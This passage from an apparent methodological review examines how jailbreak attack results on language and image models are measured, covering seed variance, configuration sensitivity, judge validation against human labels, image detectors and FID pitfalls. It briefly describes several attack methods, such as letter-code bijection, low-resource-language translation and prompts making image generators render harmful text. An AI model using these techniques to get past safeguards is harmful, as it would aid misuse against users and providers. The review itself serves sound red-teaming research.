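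Jeong and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent with the main paper, which is fair for the ranking on this model. But the main paper also compares SlotGCG's method with four GCG-type attacks on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, where all the differences are 6 points or less and some favour the original attack. If seeds matter as much on those models, differences that small are meaningless after one run.

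### The best setting and the average setting

An attack's own settings can change the result far more than a seed. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that papers should report results for every configuration they test, a configuration being one combination of settings. They propose two summary measures. The first is the *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM):

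VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all configurations work equally well and close to 1 if one works and the rest fail. The second, *Union Coverage*, is the share of base prompts for which at least one configuration succeeds.

The first example is the PAIR test on Mistral 7B already described, where the best configuration scored 69% and Union Coverage was 88%. The test used 100 prompts from HarmBench and nine configurations, which combined the three versions of the instructions with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The mean score across the configurations was 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425.

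The second example is bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter code and then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues varied how many of the 26 letters the code leaves unchanged and how many teaching examples the target gets. Across 36 configurations on Mistral 7B, the best scored 81% and the mean was 15.9%, which gives a VSM of 0.80. Each of the 100 prompts succeeded under at least one configuration, so Union Coverage was 100%.

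These figures make a good case that a single success rate can hide a lot. The VSM, however, depends heavily on which weak configurations the experimenter includes, as the published results show when recalculated for smaller groups:

| Configurations included | Best | Mean | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, all nine | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, only the three with three rounds | 69% | 59.0% | 0.14 |
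| Bijection, all 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 |
| Bijection, only the six with all 26 letters unchanged | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 |
| Bijection, only the 30 that change some letters | 28% | 6.0% | 0.79 |

For PAIR, about two thirds of the VSM comes from including runs with only one or two rounds. The number of rounds is part of the search budget, so the VSM reflects both how sensitive PAIR is to the wording of the instructions and how much it benefits from more attempts.

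The bijection attack's best configuration on Mistral 7B scored 81% with all 26 letters left unchanged, which means it sent the request in plain English after one teaching example. The best configuration that changed any letters scored 28%. The 81% configuration is close to no attack at all, but the grid has no row for the unmodified prompt, so it doesn't show how close. The same configuration scored 37% on Qwen3-0.6B and 1% on Llama 3.1 8B.

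Half of the 30 configurations that change letters scored zero on Mistral 7B. An experimenter could raise the VSM further, from 0.80 to 0.90, by adding another 36 configurations that never work, without changing the attack. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to specify the set of configurations behind the mean. That makes a VSM reproducible, but the values for two attacks still aren't comparable if their sets differ.

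Luck also raises the VSM, just as it raises the score of the best of many templates. If 36 configurations all had a true success rate of 50%, with independent errors on 100 prompts each, the VSM would be about 0.17 even though the settings make no difference.

### A control for Union Coverage

Union Coverage grows with the number of attempts. Each prompt gets 36 attempts, one per configuration, so the 100% for bijection learning is a best-of-36 result, while the 81% next to it comes from a single attempt. The judge's false positives also accumulate over the 36 attempts.

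Maple and colleagues conclude that PAIR's three sets of instructions complement each other because each succeeds on different prompts. But three runs with the same instructions would also succeed on somewhat different prompts, because PAIR's helper model makes random choices. The published rates allow a rough check. If success with one set of instructions had no connection to success with another, the chance that at least one works would be 1 minus the product of the three failure rates:

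| Rounds | Success rates of the three sets | Expected union if unrelated | Reported union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 49% | 48% |
| 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 79% | 75% |
| 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 93% | 88% |

The reported unions are slightly lower than unrelated runs would produce. The three sets therefore tend to succeed on the same prompts a little more often than chance, probably because some prompts are easier for all of them. The sets could still be complementary, with one having a special advantage on certain requests, but a union larger than the best single result isn't evidence of this.

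The missing control is to rerun one configuration as many times as there are configurations in the union. For PAIR, that means running the best instructions three times with new seeds. If these runs together also reach 88%, varying the instructions adds nothing, but if they reach only 75%, it adds 13 points. For bijection learning, the best configuration would need 36 runs.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of control to test a different idea, retraining during the attack. A helper model writes candidate prompts and retrains itself on the results while it attacks each request. In the control, the same helper writes the same number of candidates, 120 per request, but never retrains.

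On Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded on 8.7% of requests with one attempt, 63.5% with 120 attempts and no retraining, and 76.3% with 120 attempts and retraining, averaged over three versions of the helper. The control without retraining shows that about four fifths of the 68-point gain over one attempt comes from having more attempts, and the other 13 points come from retraining. Over all four targets, retraining raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%.

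Part of the remaining gain may come from the judge. The retraining reward includes the confidence score of a classifier whose verdict is also part of the final judgement. Retraining can therefore teach the helper what this classifier tends to accept, which gives it an advantage over the untrained helper. Evaluating the final results with a separate judge would show how much this matters.

Union Coverage is useful to a defender even without a control, because a real attacker can try every configuration and won't care whether success came from varying the settings or from making more attempts. For this use, papers should report the number of attempts alongside it, as with any best-of-K rate. A control is necessary when a researcher claims that different settings expose different weaknesses.

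### Choosing a setting and testing a conclusion

A researcher may rerun an attack with several values of a setting to choose the best value or to check whether a conclusion holds for other values, and these two purposes need different experiments.

To choose a hyperparameter value, researchers need prompts that won't count towards the final result. To test whether a conclusion holds at other values, they have to rerun the whole comparison at each one, including the baselines. If a new attack beats the baselines at every reasonable value, its lead doesn't depend on a lucky choice. SneakyPrompt varied only its own attack's hyperparameters, so its study shows how they affect the attack but not whether it would still beat the baselines.

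SlotGCG has a temperature setting that controls how widely the attack spreads its added text through the prompt. This is unrelated to the target's temperature, which Jeong and colleagues kept at zero. They tried six values from 1 to 64. With a value of 4, the attack performed reasonably well without defences, but its success rate fell by 45.5% on average when they added defences, compared with 30.5% for a value of 8. They chose 8 for their main experiments.

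This is a sensible way to choose, but they don't mention using a separate set of prompts for it. If they used the same 50 prompts and defences as in the main results, those results are probably somewhat too high, especially with defences. They ran no equivalent search for the baselines.

The inflation again comes from luck. If six settings each had a true success rate of 80% and independent errors, the highest of their scores on 50 prompts would average about 87%, but the winning setting would average only 80% on new prompts.

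Real inflation is often smaller because all the settings are usually tested on the same prompts, so an easy set of prompts raises all six scores together without favoring any one setting. Inflation is also smaller when one setting is clearly better, since luck then has little influence on the choice. It grows with the number of settings and falls with the number of prompts, so a search over dozens of combinations on 50 prompts is the riskiest case.

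GCG's human-checked success rate averages 54% over five seeds, but the best seed gives 68%. If a paper reported the best seed for one attack and a single typical run for another, the first could appear 14 percentage points better even if the two attacks were identical.

### How to hold prompts out

The remedy is to divide the base prompts before any tuning starts. *HarmBench* (2024) has a fixed split of 100 validation requests for developing attacks and 410 test requests for the final result. It also supplies a validation judge, which attacks can use to check their success as they search, and a test judge, which scores the final outputs. This keeps an attack from adapting to the judge that scores it. The two judges may still make some of the same errors, because the validation judge was trained on half of the test judge's examples.

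*Auto-RT* (2025), which trains a model to discover attack strategies, optimises on the first half of HarmBench's standard requests and reports results on the second half. This is much better than using one set for both. A random split would be safer, in case the list groups similar requests together.

The data has to be divided by base prompt rather than by finished attack prompt. If ten attacks rewrite each base prompt and the results are split randomly in half, nearly every base prompt will appear in both sets. *Membrane* (2026), a defence that learns from earlier attacks, avoids this by dividing the base prompts before applying the attacks. It uses 80 of HarmBench's 400 text prompts for training and 320 for evaluation.

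An attack may still search for a good prompt on each test request, because that search is part of the attack and counts towards its budget. But the researcher can't use the test results to change a setting for all requests and then run the test again. Baseline attacks should get the same tuning on the validation prompts, and then every attack should get one final test with several seeds.

Testing on held-out prompts protects only against overfitting to prompts. Results for an attack tuned and tested on Llama 2 may still not carry over to another model, so a claim about models in general also requires tests on models that were not used for tuning.

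### Do rankings survive?

*The Great Pretender* concludes that rankings are reliable but absolute success rates are not. PAIR ranked above TAP, and TAP above Best-of-N, whether the judge had to give one verdict or ten, and the order of the combinations stayed the same across seeds. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that a ranking on Vicuna reversed when they changed the number of responses and searches per attack.

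The findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things:

| Study | What changed | What happened to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *The Great Pretender* | Number of verdicts, temperatures, seeds | PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N kept their order |
| Jeong and colleagues | Seeds | SlotGCG beat GCG every time, by 18 to 38 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Responses and searches per request | DeepInception overtook rewriting |
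| He and colleagues | Target calls, from 5 to 100 | Best-of-N caught up with TAP |
| Hu and colleagues | Target model and version of the helper | PAIR and TAP changed places |

A larger budget helps attacks that keep finding new successes and does little for those that have stopped, so a ranking that is stable across seeds can still be wrong for another budget. Changing the seed repeats the same attack with different random choices, and a stricter rule for judging success lowers every attack's score, but neither gives one attack an opportunity that another lacks.

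The evidence that rankings are stable is also weak, because it comes from very few prompts and the attacks' scores fell by different amounts. Under the ten-verdict rule, PAIR fell by 16 points and one Best-of-N combination by 24, so two attacks that started 5 points apart could have swapped ranks. When the judge's temperature rose, the losses ranged from 15 to 54 points, so even attacks that started further apart could have swapped.

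Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite order. With 120 candidates per request, Best-of-N beat both PAIR and TAP in all 12 combinations of target and helper. PAIR averaged higher than TAP on Llama 3 8B (13.0% vs. 8.5%) but lower on GPT-4.1-mini (14.0% vs. 24.5%).

Much of this conflict arises because the two papers use the name "Best-of-N" for different methods. In *The Great Pretender*, it makes random changes to the prompt, up to 10,000 times, while in *Red-TTT* a helper model writes each new candidate, which is stronger per attempt. The *Red-TTT* results for PAIR and TAP are also suspiciously low. In one combination on Llama 3 8B, a single attempt succeeded on 12.5% of requests, while PAIR and TAP succeeded on 11% and 9% with up to 120 attempts. Those baselines may have been badly suited to this setup, so their ranking is weak evidence about the attacks in general.

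The reliability of a ranking from one run depends mostly on the size of the gap between the methods. In the SlotGCG experiment, the human-checked lead had a standard deviation of about 8 points across seeds. With that much variation, a method with a true lead of 26 points would almost never lose its lead in a single run, while one with a true lead of 5 points would fall behind in about a quarter of single runs.

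## Checks of judges, image detectors and test prompts against human labels

To check whether a judge is right, researchers have people label a sample of the outputs and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. Repeating a run can't replace this check. It measures how much the success rate varies, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time gives a stable, wrong rate.

### How to validate a judge

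Validation starts with a written definition of success. Two or more people then label each sampled output independently, ideally without knowing which attack or model produced it, and settle disagreements by majority vote or discussion. Comparing their labels with the judge's gives an agreement rate and counts of false positives and false negatives (successes the judge missed).

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these errors separately for each target and each attack, because equal overall accuracy can hide errors in opposite directions. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points requires labelling roughly 140 failed outputs for each attack on each target, or more than 3,300 for eight attacks on three models.

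A high agreement rate can also be less impressive than it looks. If 90% of outputs are failures, two people who each call a random 10% of outputs successes will agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can handle more than two labellers and ordered labels, such as "failed", "partial" and "successful".

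### From refusals to useful answers

Early jailbreak studies counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains that this method is easy to run and reproducible, but that a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. Other researchers used toxic-language classifiers, which can flag an insult that doesn't answer the request and miss a harmful answer that is politely worded.

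In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT to deal with "empty jailbreaks", in which the model appears to comply but gives no real help. A language model follows a written rubric. It records whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the response is. The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and the best possible answer scores 1. If success means a score above 0.5, two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5 and count as a failure, while a 4 and a 3 give 0.625 and count as a success. Under the rubric, a response with no relevant content counts as a refusal, even if it sounds willing, and the judge should ignore most disclaimers.

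StrongREJECT scores are closer to what people usually mean by a successful jailbreak, but they don't measure whether the answer is correct, so confident, detailed instructions that would never work can get full marks. Under the rubric, the judge must also choose the higher rating when unsure, which makes false positives more likely.

### Three judges, eight attacks

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with the three judges from their repeated-request test: the keyword rule for refusals, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and Qwen3-30B, a language model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric. With 50 requests and three target models, each attack had 150 cases:

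| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
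| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, ranks first under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses given to the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so it wrongly counted at least 21 responses that contained no answer.

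The disagreement is reversed for DeepInception, the fictional-scene attack. The classifier found no successes in 150 cases, and the rubric judge found 56. The classifier may miss harmful information inside a story, or the rubric judge may score stories with little usable content too highly. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and nobody has labelled these responses.

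The keyword rule is sometimes stricter than the rubric judge. When the persuasion attack targeted Vicuna, the keyword rule counted 46 successes and the rubric judge counted all 50. In at least four cases, every response contained a refusal phrase but the rubric judge still found a useful answer, which can happen because a model may apologise or object and then answer anyway.

Some of the gaps also come from how the study handled attacks that produce several responses per request. The keyword rule counted a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase, and the rubric judge used the highest score. The classifier was applied to only one response, chosen by a separate scoring model. The table therefore compares three complete procedures, whose verdicts on the same request may be based on different responses.

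### Six judges on the same labelled data

Mu's September 2026 study compared six published judges with human labels on two datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from five attacks on four models. Three people labelled each response, and their agreement was 0.823 by Krippendorff's alpha. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight attacks. It leaves out explicit refusals, so more of its responses are ambiguous.

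JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions, scores how well the response answers each one, and combines the scores. On JailbreakQR, it matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier.

On JailMeter-Eva, only 73 of the 330 responses are real successes, so a judge that always said "failure" would be 77.9% accurate. Mu's percentages are precise enough to work out how many mistakes three of the judges made:

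| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes found, out of 73 | Failures counted as successes, out of 257 | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | 73 | 0 | 22.1% |
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 65 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |
| Always "failure" | 77.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

JailbreakBench's judge gave an overall success rate within 4 points of the human one, although 30 of the 85 successes it reported were false. It also missed 18 real successes, which partly offset the false ones. These errors might not offset each other for another attack, so a success rate close to the human one is weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

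JADES leads StrongREJECT by 11 responses on JailbreakQR and seven on JailMeter-Eva, which could be chance. Both are clearly ahead of JailbreakBench's judge, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict. Mu suggests that breaking the judgement into parts makes it more accurate. The experiment supports this fairly well, because every method used the same language model except HarmBench's, which has its own classifier. Sharing a model also means that the results describe the methods rather than the judges as released, since StrongREJECT, for example, can also run as a specially trained scorer.

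Mu warns that each dataset came from researchers who also proposed one of the six judges. The researchers who proposed JADES built JailbreakQR, and those who proposed JailMeter built JailMeter-Eva. A judge and a dataset from the same people may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as success. But JADES also beat JailMeter on JailMeter-Eva, so shared assumptions can't fully explain JADES's lead.

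The human labels also depend on how partial successes are counted. Mu counted "partially successful" responses in JailbreakQR as successes, which puts judges that require a fairly complete answer at a disadvantage.

Mu reports totals for each dataset, with no breakdown by attack or target. Chouldechova and colleagues collected examples of why such a breakdown matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who tested an attack on Anthropic's models, found that two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as harmful, but rarely made this error on other models. In the same work, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a ChatGPT judge, with rates of 64% and 36%.

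### Image detectors that disagree

The same problem affects images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, a different team from the inventors of SneakyPrompt, present an attack called MIND that adjusts its prompts to the defence it seems to be facing. They tested it on 95 sexual prompts and counted a success when NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged the image. They then scored some of the results again with another detector, Falconsai:

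| Defence | Success according to NudeNet | Success according to Falconsai |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 84.21% |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 98.95% | 84.21% |
| Keyword list | 93.68% | 84.21% |
| Text classifier | 80.00% | 86.32% |
| SLD (steers the generator away from unsafe content) | 55.79% | 58.95% |
| ESD (removes concepts from the generator) | 36.84% | 38.95% |

With NudeNet as the detector, the text classifier is the strongest of the four filters, 20 points ahead of the image classifier. With Falconsai, the text classifier is the weakest, though by only two images out of 95. SLD and ESD, which change the generator, are the strongest defences with either detector.

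The large gap between the four filters and the two changes to the generator holds across detectors, but the order of the filters doesn't, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues say that the trends are consistent. They also didn't rescore the rival attacks. With NudeNet as the judge, MIND beat an attack called MMA by only 4 points against the image classifier, far less than the 16 points that MIND lost when the detector changed. MIND's lead of about 38 points over MMA against the text classifier is much more likely to hold with another detector.

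The measured success rate also depends on the detector's threshold. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues raised NudeNet's threshold to 0.4, MIND's success rate on the image generator SDXL fell from 97.89% to 78.95%. For violent images they used the detector Q16 and raised its threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.9 because they saw too many false positives. A success rate based on Q16 is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

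### Human checks of image judges

Only human labels can show whether NudeNet's 100% or Falconsai's 84% is more accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had two people check 100 random samples and reported a kappa above 0.82, apparently for agreement between the two. They described agreement between people and the automated judge as high but gave no figure, so their check can't settle this.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares its GPT-4o judge with human labels. Its attack, ETCH, makes image generators draw pictures that contain harmful text, for example on a document or a whiteboard. GPT-4o reads the text in the picture, then decides whether it is harmful and whether it matches the original request. Three volunteers who had not helped design the attack applied the same two criteria to a random subset of images. Their majority vote agreed with GPT-4o 92.5% of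 the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

Ying and colleagues don't give the size of the subset. With 40 images, 92.5% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 97%, and with 200 images, from about 88% to 95%. They also don't break the result down by attack, although they say that some rival attacks produce distorted, illegible text, and GPT-4o may make different mistakes on that than on clear text.

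ETCH beats the strongest competing method by about 30 points on average, so the judge's 7.5% error rate is unlikely to explain the lead. But the competing methods are often only a few points apart, which is too close for this judge to rank them reliably.

### One detector in several roles

In an image study, a detector can guide the attack's search, act as the target's filter, or judge the final picture. Every attack would score zero if the same detector were both filter and judge. Using the detector that guides the search as the judge probably inflates the success rate, because the search can find pictures that the detector misclassifies.

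In the detector table, all three rates above 90% fell, and all three rates of 80% or less rose. MIND's use of NudeNet in both roles could explain this pattern even if NudeNet and Falconsai are equally accurate. Against the image classifier, every search ended with a picture that NudeNet flagged, so a second detector could only lower the rate. Against the text classifier, 19 of the 95 searches failed according to NudeNet, and a second detector could raise the rate by flagging pictures from those failures.

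Successes are also hard to interpret when the filter and the judge are different detectors. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a success only if a picture gets past every active filter and Q16 or NudeNet then flags it as unsafe. When one of the filters examines images, every success is a picture on which two detectors disagree, so either the filter missed an unsafe picture or the judge flagged a safe one.

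False alarms can make up a large share of these successes even when both detectors are accurate. Suppose an attack produces 500 unsafe and 500 harmless pictures, and each detector is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The filter lets through 25 of the unsafe pictures, and the judge flags about 24 of them. It also lets through 475 of the harmless ones, and the judge wrongly flags about 24 of those. Half of the reported successes are false. To find these errors, people need to check only the 48 pictures counted as successes instead of all 1,000.

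Wen and colleagues also use CLIP similarity both to guide the search and to report how well the picture matches the prompt, so that score isn't independent of the search either.

It is unclear how much results are distorted when the same model helps run an attack and judges the answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and also judged the answers. On Vicuna, it gave the maximum score for all 50 requests, which is suspicious. But Qwen3-30B also guided PAIR's search, and its scores gave PAIR a success rate of 20.7%, against 46.0% from the classifier, so sharing a model does not always lead to lenient scoring.

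ETCH normally uses different models to guide the search and to judge the result. Ying and colleagues also tried other models as the guide, including GPT-4o, which is their usual judge, and the success rate changed negligibly. However, the attack had at most two rounds of feedback, and a longer search would have had more opportunity to adapt to the judge.

### Test prompts that are not harmful

A jailbreak test needs harmful base prompts, even if its judge of compliance is perfect. Chu and colleagues, whose comparison of 17 attacks appeared earlier in this report, wrote 160 prompts to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Without any attack, 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, at least 80% did.

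Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were not clear violations. Some of the adult-content prompts ask for tips on using dating apps or ask how adult websites charge customers. A model that answers these isn't necessarily unsafe.

They checked the ten "political activities" prompts against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular groups. Complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two.

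Most of the ten prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign emails, without naming a candidate or an issue. A model can reply that it can and ask for details, which gives the user nothing prohibited. Other prompts don't specify that the campaign is political, and Llama 3 answered one of them as a marketing question. Several borderline cases depend on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" a prohibited activity.

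In the example answers, Llama 3 refused the only one of ten prompts that clearly broke the policy and responded in some way to the other nine. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success would give a misleading success rate of 90%.

Chu and colleagues concluded from this category that attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They labeled ten prompts by reading them closely, and other readers might classify some of the borderline ones differently. But moving a few prompts between groups wouldn't make the set a good test of OpenAI's policy.

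Harmless prompts distort comparisons between attacks less, because every attack is tested on the same ones. They still raise all the scores and leave fewer prompts that can distinguish a better attack from a worse one. They can also affect how judges are validated. JailbreakQR takes some of its questions from JailbreakRadar, the published version of Chu and colleagues' study, so some responses that people labelled as successful jailbreaks may be ordinary answers to acceptable questions.

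## Image-quality scores and the images they leave out

Papers on text-to-image attacks often report FID, the CLIP score or both as evidence that the attack preserved the original request. Neither score measures how harmful or beautiful an image is. Papers also tend to calculate them only from images that got past the filter, which can make the better of two attacks look worse.

### How FID works

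FID compares two sets of images and can't score a single image. In a jailbreak paper, one set comes from the attack. The other, the *reference set*, often comes from a generator with its filter removed. The calculation has three steps:

1. A neural network called Inception V3, which learned to recognise objects in photographs, converts each image into 2,048 numbers called features.
2. For each set, the researcher calculates the average of every feature (the vector μ) and how the features vary, separately and together (the covariance matrix Σ).
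3. The researcher combines these into one distance, where A is the attack's set and R is the reference set:

FID = ‖μ_A − μ_R‖² + Tr(Σ_A + Σ_R − 2(Σ_A Σ_R)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the averages. The second compares the spreads, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the attack's images had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reference images had 5 and 2, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2.

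A low FID against unfiltered images means that the attack's images, as a group, resemble what the generator would produce without a filter, including its usual flaws. FID doesn't depend on which prompt produced which image, so an attack that produced the right 200 images but matched each one to the wrong prompt would get the same score.

### Different reference sets, different scores

*Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that only copies its training images. Its FID is 0 when the training images are the reference set, but above 0 when the reference set is unseen test images.

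The SneakyPrompt preprint uses two reference sets for unsafe images. One contains 1,000 images that Stable Diffusion made from the unsafe base prompts without a filter, and the other contains about 40,000 real unsafe images. The same images from attacks on Stable Diffusion's own filter score 108.31 with the first set and 132.01 with the second.

The preprint gives two other scores that help to interpret the 132.01. The unfiltered Stable Diffusion images score 113.20 against the real ones, so even a generator with no filter scores well above zero. Pictures of cats and dogs score 299.06. The attack's score is therefore much closer to that of the unfiltered images than to that of unrelated pictures. The preprint gives no similar lower limit for the 108.31. The experimenters could have found one by generating a fresh batch of unfiltered images, as many as the attack produced, and scoring it against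 the first reference set.

SneakyPrompt's FID on DALL·E 2 is 164.12, but the reference images came from Stable Diffusion. The two generators produce images in different styles, so some of that distance would probably remain even if the attack preserved every request.

Which generator has the lowest FID can also depend on the network that supplies the features. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) compared three generators of chest X-rays on 16 groups of patients left out of training. Their own generator had the lowest average FID in all 16 groups with features from a network trained on medical images, but in only 12 with Inception features. They also advise against comparing FID between groups, because a group whose real images are alike may be easier to match. The same caution applies to comparing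 an attack's FID between categories of prompts.

### The CLIP score

CLIP has a text encoder T and an image encoder I, which turn a prompt and an image into lists of numbers that can be compared. For OptJail, the attack that rewrites prompts using a filter's feedback, Chen and colleagues define the score for base prompt p and image x as the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CLIP score = T(p) · I(x) / (‖T(p)‖ ‖I(x)‖)

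Scoring images against the base prompt is important because an attack that asked for a bowl of fruit instead of a cat would score well against its own prompt.

The score can in theory reach 1, but good matches usually score around 0.3. When Chen and colleagues gave SneakyPrompt's 200 unsafe prompts to the image generator FLUX.1 unchanged, the average score was 0.288. They call this average an upper bound, although individual images can exceed it.

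Chen and colleagues also state that the CLIP score is not a safety metric. If the base prompt asks for a cat asleep on a sunny windowsill, a picture of the windowsill without the cat could still score fairly well. An image that matches the setting of an unsafe request but leaves out the unsafe part could do the same.

### Why small sets raise FID

Suppose a researcher draws two sets of images from the same generator with the same prompts. The true distance between them is zero, but the averages will differ slightly by chance. FID squares that difference, so chance can only add to it. For the first term of the formula, the expected excess is

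Tr(Σ_A)/N_A + Tr(Σ_R)/N_R

where N_A and N_R are the numbers of images. Halving both doubles the excess. Tr(Σ_A) is the total variance of the attack's features, so an attack that produces more varied images gets a larger excess from the same number of images. The second term adds to the problem, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million separate entries and 100 images can't pin them down.

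Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the whole score follows roughly the same pattern. With N generated images and a fixed reference set, the expected result is

FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N

where FID_∞ is the value with unlimited images and the slope K depends on the generator. They plotted FID against 1/N for several generators and got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Two models with the same architecture, trained separately, even changed places as N changed.

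Scoring two models on equal numbers of images doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Suppose model 1 has a true FID of 20 and a slope of 2,000, and model 2 has a true FID of 22 and a slope of 1,000. With 10,000 images each, model 1 scores 20.2 and model 2 scores 22.1, which is the right order. With 200 images each, model 1 scores 30 and model 2 scores 27, so the ranking is reversed.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how small image sets affect FID. They kept the generator and the pool of images fixed and reduced both sets to the same size. FID was 12.3% higher with 150 images than with 600, and 25.1% higher with 60 than with 600. These figures come from X-rays and medical features, so the percentages may differ for the images in jailbreak papers.

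However, when they corrected for the number of generated images, the order of the generators stayed the same in all 42 groups they could check. The slopes varied by only about 9% between groups of patients, so the bias was nearly the same for all the generators and mostly cancelled out. The bias is therefore most likely to distort rankings when the sets differ in size or when the generators, or attacks, produce very different kinds of images.

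The bias also shrinks quickly as sets grow. If it is inversely proportional to the number of images, going from 25,000 to 50,000 images reduces it by only 1/125 as much as going from 200 to 400. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (Khan, 2026) scores samplers on sets of 25,000 images and discusses differences of about one point. Attack papers often have 200 images or fewer, which is too few to support distinctions that fine.

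### Scoring only the survivors

A blocked prompt produces no image to score. In the study of PromptTune, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts, Jiang and colleagues calculated FID only from images that got past the filter. Each of their three test sets has 100 prompts. Against one text filter, a rival attack called MMA had a bypass rate of 3% on one set and 5% on another, with FIDs of 441 and 373. With one image per prompt, those scores come from three and five images. No prompts from another rival, Ring-A-Bell, passed that filter on one set, and the table lists its FID as 0. The 0 presumably means that there were no images to score, although it would otherwise be a perfect FID.

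Jiang and colleagues also tested MACE, a method that removes unsafe concepts from the generator and blocks nothing, so every attack has 100 images to score. Ring-A-Bell and the basic version of PromptTune write their prompts without consulting the target, so the same prompts presumably faced both defences. The numbers in brackets are the images behind each score, assuming one per prompt:

| Prompt set | Ring-A-Bell, keyword filter | PromptTune, keyword filter | Gap | Ring-A-Bell, MACE | PromptTune, MACE | Gap |
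|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56k | 273 (9) | 164 (90) | 109 | 237 (100) | 204 (100) | 33 |
| Civitai | 290 (6) | 158 (70) | 132 | 257 (100) | 228 (100) | 29 |
| ShortPrompt | 249 (5) | 160 (91) | 89 | 234 (100) | 204 (100) | 30 |

PromptTune has the lower FID every time, but its lead is about three to five times as large when Ring-A-Bell has fewer than ten images. The lead with MACE is the better estimate of how the attacks differ, though MACE changes the images and may hide some of the difference.

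A higher bypass rate can come with a higher FID. Jiang and colleagues trained PromptTune at three learning rates (the size of each training step). On NSFW-56k, the bypass rate rose from 51% to 71% to 92%, and FID rose from 183 to 207 to 235. The other two prompt sets show the same pattern. The number of images can't explain the rise in FID, because more images should lower it.

Jiang and colleagues describe a trade-off between bypass rate and FID, which would mean that stronger training makes the attack stray further from the request. Alternatively, the additional prompts that passed may have been harder to preserve, while the attack did just as well as before on the others. Calculating FID only on the prompts that passed at all three learning rates would help separate these explanations.

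Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the attack MIND, acknowledge the selection problem. They write that MIND's scores cover a wider and more difficult range of prompts, while its rivals have smaller, easier sets, which favours the rivals. Their tests used 95 sexual prompts against each of 16 defences and commercial systems, or 1,520 cases in all, so the published success rates reveal how many successes each attack had:

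| Attack | Successes | Average CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND, with Llama | 1,095 | 0.300 | 110.03 |
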